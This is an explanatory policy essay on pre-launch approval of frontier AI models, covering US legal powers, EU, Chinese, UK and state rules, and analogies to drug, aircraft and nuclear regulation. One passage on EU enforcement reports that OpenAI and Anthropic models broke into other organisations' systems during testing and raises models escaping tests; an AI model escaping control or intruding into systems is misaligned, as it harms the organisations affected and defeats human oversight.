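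An AI company would therefore need more than the argument that the ordinary meaning of "release" excludes a chatbot's answers, which is even harder to win because the word comes from the regulations. It would do better to argue that Congress limited the department to exports and that use inside the United States is plainly not an export. Even then, judges give additional deference on matters of national security.

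Political pressure may achieve more than litigation, but outsiders get little information about export decisions. Moloney (2025) found a lack of transparency and long delays in how the department handles its list of restricted foreign parties. She wants officials to give affected parties a justification based on facts.

### The other four powers

**The Defense Production Act** lets the president put defence contracts ahead of private ones and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. It also lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on the Act, and nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump rescinded it. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might let the president require cloud companies to favour customers whom the government has vetted, which could slow a developer down. But the Act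 exists to get supplies to the government. Its section on hoarding covers scarce materials, and model weights aren't scarce because anyone with a copy can make another. If officials used the Act to forbid a launch, the developer could challenge the order in court, and Mark and Scher consider the risk of losing too high for the government to depend on the Act.

**Emergency economic powers** cover foreign customers better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president prohibit transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so remote use is less of an obstacle here. Courts can review sanctions under the APA, though they defer heavily to the president on security.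 The main obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a chatbot's answers. An existing emergency over information technology wouldn't help much, because it targets imports from foreign adversaries. A purely domestic launch would lie largely outside the Act.

**The Federal Trade Commission** can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If Larkfield advertised that Osprey could not help hackers while its own tests showed the opposite, the commission could seek a court injunction even before launch, and Larkfield would have a hearing before a judge. If Larkfield described the danger honestly, the commission would need to prove unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This could be difficult because a hospital that suffers an attack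 may not be Larkfield's customer, and a criminal would have carried out the attack. A court may also doubt that Congress meant the commission's 1914 statute to settle how the country governs AI. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* raises this problem about federal rules that would displace state AI laws.

**Procurement designations** let the government refuse to buy from a company and, in some cases, keep its products out of contractors' work. One defence procurement law, section 3252 of title 10, defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's use of this label against Anthropic "legally dubious", and the company was still fighting it in court in June. A designation can cost a developer a lot of money and serve as a threat, but it doesn't stop a launch. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier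 AI*, groups it with export controls as a tool officials could use to punish a company that displeases them.

### Why a new approval regime would need Congress

If officials tried to build a licensing system out of one of these laws, it could be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic or political importance to point to "clear congressional authorization". The Supreme Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had read its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" as permission to push electricity generation away from coal. The phrase arguably allowed this, but the Court required more explicit authorization for a plan that would restructure the energy market.

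Mark and Scher have no doubt that courts would treat the approval of AI models as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no federal agency currently has the power to restrict frontier models in general. Their conclusion seems right for a permanent licensing system but less certain for a single export order, because judges defer more to the executive in foreign affairs.

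Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as they did for forty years. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what the law means. The ruling would weaken the Federal Trade Commission's position if it stretched the word "unfair" to cover model launches. It may do little to help a company challenge an export order, because the Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions don't apply to those orders. The test in *Changji* was already harder on companies than the old rule of deference.

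Even with a clear statute, an agency would need time to write its criteria. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a final review. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time officials need to draft the rule and answer comments. By comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released its successor within about two months. Congress could shorten the process or waive parts of it, and the law already has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. But even in a faster process, the agency must explain its decisions, since courts can overturn rules that are "arbitrary" or contradict the evidence.

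### Would approval violate the First Amendment?

A prior restraint is an official act that forbids expression before it happens, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the test that emerged was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government rarely wins such an order. In 1979 a federal judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the subject.

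It is unclear how much of an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated his source code as speech, partly because researchers used it to exchange ideas, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also think a model's answers probably count as its user's speech. A licensing law could therefore restrict protected speech even if the weights have no protection.

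Mark and Scher nevertheless argue that approval would be lawful if Congress enacted it with the right procedure. The same study now appears as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). Its argument starts from cases about permits for films, parades and adult businesses, in which the Supreme Court accepted some licensing of expression under four conditions:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
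- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government, not the applicant, has to justify a refusal.

The 2026 arrangements would do badly on this list if a court treated them as a licence to speak. Lutnick left it to Anthropic to apply for permission. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the June order's threshold, because the threshold is classified.

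The strongest objection to the argument is that safety tests assess a model's words. A regulator who refuses a model because it explains how to make a pathogen is objecting to the content of its text. Courts call such rules content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a narrow rule that serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher answer that the regulator is targeting dangerous conduct, but they concede that a court could well disagree. Critics can also point out that safety training sometimes shifts a model's political leanings, so a rule about weapons could change its answers about elections.

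If strict scrutiny applies, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not demand proof of an imminent attack. The ruling helps the government justify acting on risks it has not yet seen. But the ban applied to support for named foreign groups, whereas refusing a launch would keep a general-purpose tool from everyone. The comparison is more convincing for a narrow rule on biological weapons than for a broad rule on loss of control, a risk that Mark and Scher admit some judges may find too abstract.

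Londoño, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that any licensing agency would be likely to punish companies the government dislikes, which is especially dangerous when the product generates speech. Yet he considers the informal system of 2026 worse in some ways, because a law would at least require the government to give public reasons and allow appeals.

The study is a useful overview, but it isn't settled legal opinion. Its sponsor, a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as outside the team's expertise and only a starting point. The study also discusses due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states, but a federal licensing law would have to satisfy the similar guarantee in the Fifth.

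### A stop order on launch day

Suppose Larkfield plans to launch Osprey at noon on 1 June. At nine that morning it receives a letter like the one Anthropic received, requiring a licence before any foreign national can use the model. The letter mentions military intelligence but gives no details.

Larkfield must comply at once or risk prosecution. It can still serve people it has verified as citizens or permanent residents, and its lawyers should ask officials that morning whether they would accept such a launch. The lawyers should also ask for the evidence. Officials may refuse to share it, but if Larkfield learns which flaw worried them, it can start fixing that flaw, which is how Anthropic got Fable back.

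Larkfield has two formal routes inside the department. It can apply for a licence, and officials have up to 90 days under the regulations to decide or send the case to the president. It can also appeal within 45 days, but the order stays in force unless the department suspends it. The appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the export control bureau. If the commerce secretary signed the letter, as Lutnick did in June, Larkfield would be asking the under secretary to overrule his superior.

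Larkfield can also go to a federal district court within a day or two and ask for a temporary restraining order, followed by a preliminary injunction. It must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm no later payment can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. Lost customers and a missed launch help with the harm. The likelihood of winning is harder, and it depends on the claim:

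| Larkfield's argument | Its prospects |
|---|---|
| The finding about military intelligence is wrong | Very poor. Ultra vires review does not reach ordinary factual errors |
| The department broke its own regulations | Poor. The D.C. Circuit doubts that it can hear such claims |
| Use by people inside the United States is not an export under the Act | Better, but the error must be obvious |
| The order restrains speech or denies due process | Uncertain. Courts are reluctant to close off constitutional claims, but no precedent covers remote access to a model |

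A judge could rule on emergency relief within days, but an appeal takes far longer. In *Changji*, the appeals court ruled more than eight months after the district court's opinion, when the company had already been on the department's list for almost two years. Osprey would probably be obsolete after half that time.

The government can also end a case by withdrawing the restriction being challenged. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing the company's licence applications. A suit over the Fable shutdown ended similarly. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued eleven days after the order and asked a judge to vacate it, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the department of exceeding its authority under both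 the export statute and the emergency powers law. Access returned about a week later, and Legion dropped the case, which its lawyer discussed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether a conversation with a model is an export.

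## Do US states, the EU, the UK or China require approval before launch?

Only China comes close to requiring approval before launch. Its internet regulator reviews chatbots and similar services before the public can use them, although this is officially called a filing, not a licence. In the European Union, developers must assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. The European Commission can block a model in an emergency, but otherwise developers can launch without its approval. California and New York require developers to publish and report information. In Britain, developers voluntarily let a government institute test their models.

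### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which the Commission says has 60 independent experts.

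*Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or they know that it will. Suppose Larkfield plans to train its Osprey model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield already knows that Osprey will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission well before it has a model to launch. It may argue that Osprey is an exception because it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, Larkfield has to meet the stricter duties, but it can still launch.

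artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out those duties. Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't specify how much risk may remain or require anyone's approval.

#### The Code of Practice

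The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that most leading Western developers signed, with Meta the main exception. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

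The Code's safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a framework that defines in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It then compares each new model's test results with that framework, and promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It normally also needs outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

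A company that has signed the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the EU market. In some cases the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as the office has an interim version. Officials may then not see the complete safety case until Europeans have been using the model for three weeks. Under the Code, the company decides whether to launch, using criteria it wrote itself.

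#### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. By May 2026, it had met Anthropic several times without getting access to Mythos Preview, and a spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began (Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026).

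The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models itself or through independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Refusing to answer a request for information is punishable on its own (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

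All of this could happen after a launch. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, contains the power most relevant to approval. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, which it can make on first examination without a full investigation. The Commission could use this power on the day of a launch, much as the US Commerce Department used its export powers three days after one.

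A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that the Act itself provides only for requesting measures. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions about evaluations and the procedure for fines, and EU law does not let implementing rules add essential new powers to a statute. The Commission could reply that urgent measures are an ordinary part of enforcement procedure. No court has yet ruled on this question, so the power is less secure than the regulation's wording suggests.

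A developer still has more protection in the EU than Anthropic had in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and let it see the documents that the findings mention. The developer can challenge the final decision in the EU's courts. If the two sides negotiate, Article 93 lets the Commission make the developer's promises binding by formal decision. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, so much of the pressure on companies will probably remain out of public view.

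#### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known change delays the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules on frontier models are separate. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over these models. The consolidated text of 27 July keeps the 10^25 presumption, the two-week notice and the power to request a recall.

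The amendments expand the AI Office's role to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of those systems needs an outside check before sale, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission responsible for that check. This is approval before launch, but it applies to a finished system for a regulated purpose, so Osprey could become available across Europe as a general chatbot without it.

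#### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents.

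The incidents happened in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

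The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over testing at that stage. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act did not apply before launch. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models used only within a company, along with the objections to them. The Commission's case for authority before launch looks reasonable when the developer plans to offer the model to European customers, but much weaker when it never intends to sell the model there.

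The visible effect of the EU system on companies so far is delay. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to arrive in the EU a few weeks late while developers finish their compliance work. He also reports concern that the US government will treat enforcement against American developers as an attack on the country's commercial interests.

### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that officials can apply to almost any popular chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

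Chinese regulators review generative AI services before they open to the public, although the written rules look like a notification requirement. Article 17 refers to the older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file within ten working days after its service starts. Under the stricter procedure for generative AI, the company submits its assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there examine the documents and try out the service before passing the case to the national regulator. The company opens the service once both levels have cleared it. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually has a simpler local registration.

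Baidu presented Ernie Bot, one of the first services to be cleared, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after official clearance. Part of the delay arose because the rules were still being prepared for most of that period. According to the regulator, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

#### What reviewers test

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, and that became the basis of a national standard in 2025, contains unusually exact requirements:

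- The company draws at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- It keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of another set, which it ought to answer. This stops a company from passing by making the model refuse everything.

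The document lists 31 risks to test for. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or undermining national unity. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of people's rights, including privacy. The list has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, and a model could get a perfect score while being very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

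China's system amounts to approval for public chatbots, because in practice a company cannot launch one until officials have accepted its filing. Officials can order a company that launches anyway to suspend the service, and they can block foreign services that break the rules. But the Measures exempt research and use inside an organisation, and they cover services and do not mention publishing model weights. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without this review.

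#### What new legislation could add

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing rules leave out. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. That warning makes it more likely that a future law would address loss of control.

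Neither publication commits the government to licensing frontier models. The timing is also uncertain, since the State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without publishing a draft.

### The UK's testing by agreement

British law does not require a developer to notify the government of a new frontier model, submit it for testing or wait for approval before launching it. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. Its access to models depends on promises that leading developers made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and on later agreements with individual companies. If the institute finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer and advise ministers, but it cannot stop the launch.

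This has worked better than one might expect, given that UK AISI has no power to compel anyone. For example, it was able to test Fable 5 before release. But Britain could not have legally required access if Washington had not withdrawn its reported request that US developers stop sharing models with the institute.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill, and no such law existed by late 2026. Other laws apply once a product is available. Under the Online Safety Act, for instance, the media regulator Ofcom can fine certain online services over illegal content and, in serious cases, ask a court to restrict access to them. The Act was not written to address AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks.

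### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

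Large developers must publish the risk plan described earlier and explain any material change within 30 days. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. "Deploy" includes giving the model to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release like Mythos Preview would probably count, because the partners used the model to secure their own software.

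No official reads the report before launch, and none can block the launch. The law can still make some launches illegal. If Larkfield's published plan rules out releasing a model that gives real help with bioweapons, and it releases Osprey after finding that Osprey gives such help, it has broken its duty to follow the plan. The attorney general could then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general might also try suing under California's general unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Even then, the judge would be enforcing Larkfield's own plan, and a vaguer plan would have left the company free to launch.

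California came closer to a launch standard with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop them.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the office does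 not review models for approval. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a single national policy have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

President Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal to Congress to override conflicting state laws, except on subjects such as child safety.

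An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. One of the federal government's arguments in court is that a state may not regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge to the reports SB 53 requires may have better prospects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they treat categories such as hate speech. California could answer that test results on weapons and hacking are closer to ordinary facts about a product.

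If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would lose their main statutory duty to publish safety information about new frontier models. Federal export controls would still apply.

The table compares the rules for a new frontier model offered to the public. New York's entries describe the law that takes effect in January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Who must be told | Who must agree | Standard | What happens on refusal |
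|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Nobody | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks; Code signatories set their own acceptable levels | No routine refusal. The Commission can block a model urgently, or request its withdrawal and fine the developer |
| China | Provincial and national internet regulators | The regulators, in practice | Set pass rates, mainly for content | The public service cannot open; officials can suspend one that opens anyway |
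| UK | Nobody by law; UK AISI by agreement | Nobody | None in law | UK AISI cannot refuse a launch |
| California | The public, by the time of deployment; state officials about internal risks and incidents | Nobody | The developer's own published plan | No power to refuse. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The public and a new state office | Nobody | The developer's own published plan | No power to refuse. Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

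## Can product review for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants carry over to AI models?

People who want the US government to approve AI models usually have an existing regulator in mind. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to the review of new medicines, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). The White House soon softened the idea. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse releases. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) pointed to the vetting of cars, medicines and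 nuclear technology.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no approval to sell them, so cars are a poor example of product approval. Medicines, aircraft and reactors do need approval, but their regulators decide in quite different ways.

### Medicines: trials for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its power over new medicines after one sold in 1937 killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The medicine, a liquid for throat infections, contained an antifreeze ingredient. S.E. Massengill, the company that sold it, had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. Officials could seize the bottles only because the name "elixir" wrongly implied that they contained alcohol, which broke a labelling rule. The Commerce Department similarly relied on export rules against Anthropic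 in 2026. Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety from 1938 and of effectiveness from 1962.

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. Officials have 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the phases that follow. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a dose the body tolerates. In phase 2, they look for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients. In phase 3, they test whether the drug helps a specific population, in trials of 300 to 3,000 patients.

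About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The trials therefore eliminate far more drugs than the final decision does.

The company then applies to sell the drug for a stated use. For a new kind of drug, officials take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. They then aim to decide within six months if the drug has priority, or ten months if it doesn't. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year estimates the median time from application to approval at 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. According to *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the FDA's main drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them without asking the company to resubmit, and it also sent 19 refusal letters.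 Drug review takes a large staff. In fiscal 2025, the FDA collected $1.458 billion in fees from drug companies, and fees and public money together funded the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees.

After all this, the FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients, which falls short of having "proven" it safe in the sense Hassett suggested. The agency can approve a cancer drug that makes people violently ill, though it would reject a headache pill with the same effects. Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after sales begin, and can order further trials, change the label or withdraw its approval. Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart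 attacks and strokes.

### Aircraft: failure rates and delegated checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the design of a new aircraft through type certification. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply and which tests will show that the aircraft meets them. The tests include ground tests, such as loading the structure with heavy weights, and flights in a wide range of conditions. The manufacturer needs a separate production certificate to build copies of the approved design.

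For systems whose failure could cause a crash, FAA guidance sets a numerical target: a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause one. The number comes from old accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

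10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights can't confirm this directly. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if the sensors aren't independent, for example because the same ice can block both.

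The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of the design comply. The agency therefore doesn't have to check every calculation itself or employ an expert on every component, but this arrangement can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight far below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Because of that rating, the program did not have to undergo the strictest analysis, and Boeing could rely on a single sensor. Boeing also made the program about four times as powerful during development, and investigators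 later found that key FAA officials had not known about the change.

Delegation contributed to the failure because people on Boeing's payroll handled much of the review and had reason to avoid delay. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical systems. Ending delegation might not have prevented the failure, since a government engineer could have accepted the same assumption about pilots. But an engineer who knew about the stronger version of MCAS would have had a better chance of questioning it. AI developers already run most of the safety tests on their own models, so an approval regime for AI would begin with much of the work delegated.

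The MAX is also a reason to be careful with aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* supports its case for FAA-style approval with a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the MAX crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The count is also out of date, because a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though that accident had more to do with air traffic than with aircraft design.

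### Nuclear plants: permits and risk calculations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a reactor for a particular place. Its reviewers consider earthquakes, floods and the number of people living nearby as well as the design. A company can get a permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it or, under newer rules, a single combined licence. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first of their two new reactors began commercial operation in July 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

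Reviewers also use probabilistic risk assessment, a method for calculating how often a plant would suffer a serious accident. Engineers list the events that could start one and trace what would have to fail next. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its emergency generators then fail one time in 1,000, and the crew fails to restore power in time on one of every ten such occasions. The estimated frequency of this accident is:

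0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year, or once in 200,000 years

Engineers add up the results for all the sequences they have identified. The NRC's usual benchmark for the total is one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. This benchmark supports a broader goal from 1986 that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1%, or about one chance in two million per year, to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The commission treats these numbers as goals, and a plant must still meet detailed engineering rules.

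Meltdowns have been more frequent than the benchmark. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted down in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of these reactors were older designs outside the NRC's control. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them together.

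### Do frontier models meet the same conditions?

These reviews depend on six conditions, which each industry meets in its own way.

| Condition | Medicine | Aircraft | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A disease, a dose and a group of patients | Flight within set limits of weight, speed and height | Power generation at one site |
| Stable product | The same compound in every pill | One approved design | One plant, with reviewed alterations |
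| Theory of failure | Toxicology, such as damage to the liver | Physics and the wear of parts | An overheated core that releases radiation |
| Measurable outcome | Recovery, illness and death | Failures per flight hour | Core damage per year of operation |
| Failure data | Trials and reports from doctors | Decades of accident investigations | Many records of failed parts, few of melted cores |
| Control after approval | Stop sales | Ground the fleet | Shut down the plant |

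Two studies from 2024 took different views on whether AI is similar enough to these products for the same kind of review to work. *Certified Safe* argued that it is, because leading developers all build models in much the same way and only a few companies can afford to. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It suggested that FDA-style review would work best for finished applications, such as a tool that reads medical scans, and might be unworkable for the general models they are built on.

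AI Now's objection starts with how many uses a model can have. Osprey, the model from the imaginary developer Larkfield, might write software, answer a medical question and plan a holiday for one customer in an afternoon, so officials can't list every possible harm in advance. Amodei avoids part of this problem by limiting review to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. This defines the harms more clearly, but the benefits are still hard to measure. The FDA can weigh a drug's side effects against the number of patients who recover, while a reviewer of Osprey would have no similar figure for how much its hacking skills help people who repair software.

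AI models are stable products in some respects but not others. Two copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas two pills of the same drug differ slightly. But Osprey's behaviour also depends on its filters, its instructions and the tools it can use, and Larkfield may change any of these in a week. Customers can also adapt some models cheaply by training a small set of extra weights. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks which of these adaptations would count as new products. Counting all of them would give officials too many to examine, while counting none could let a dangerous adaptation escape review.

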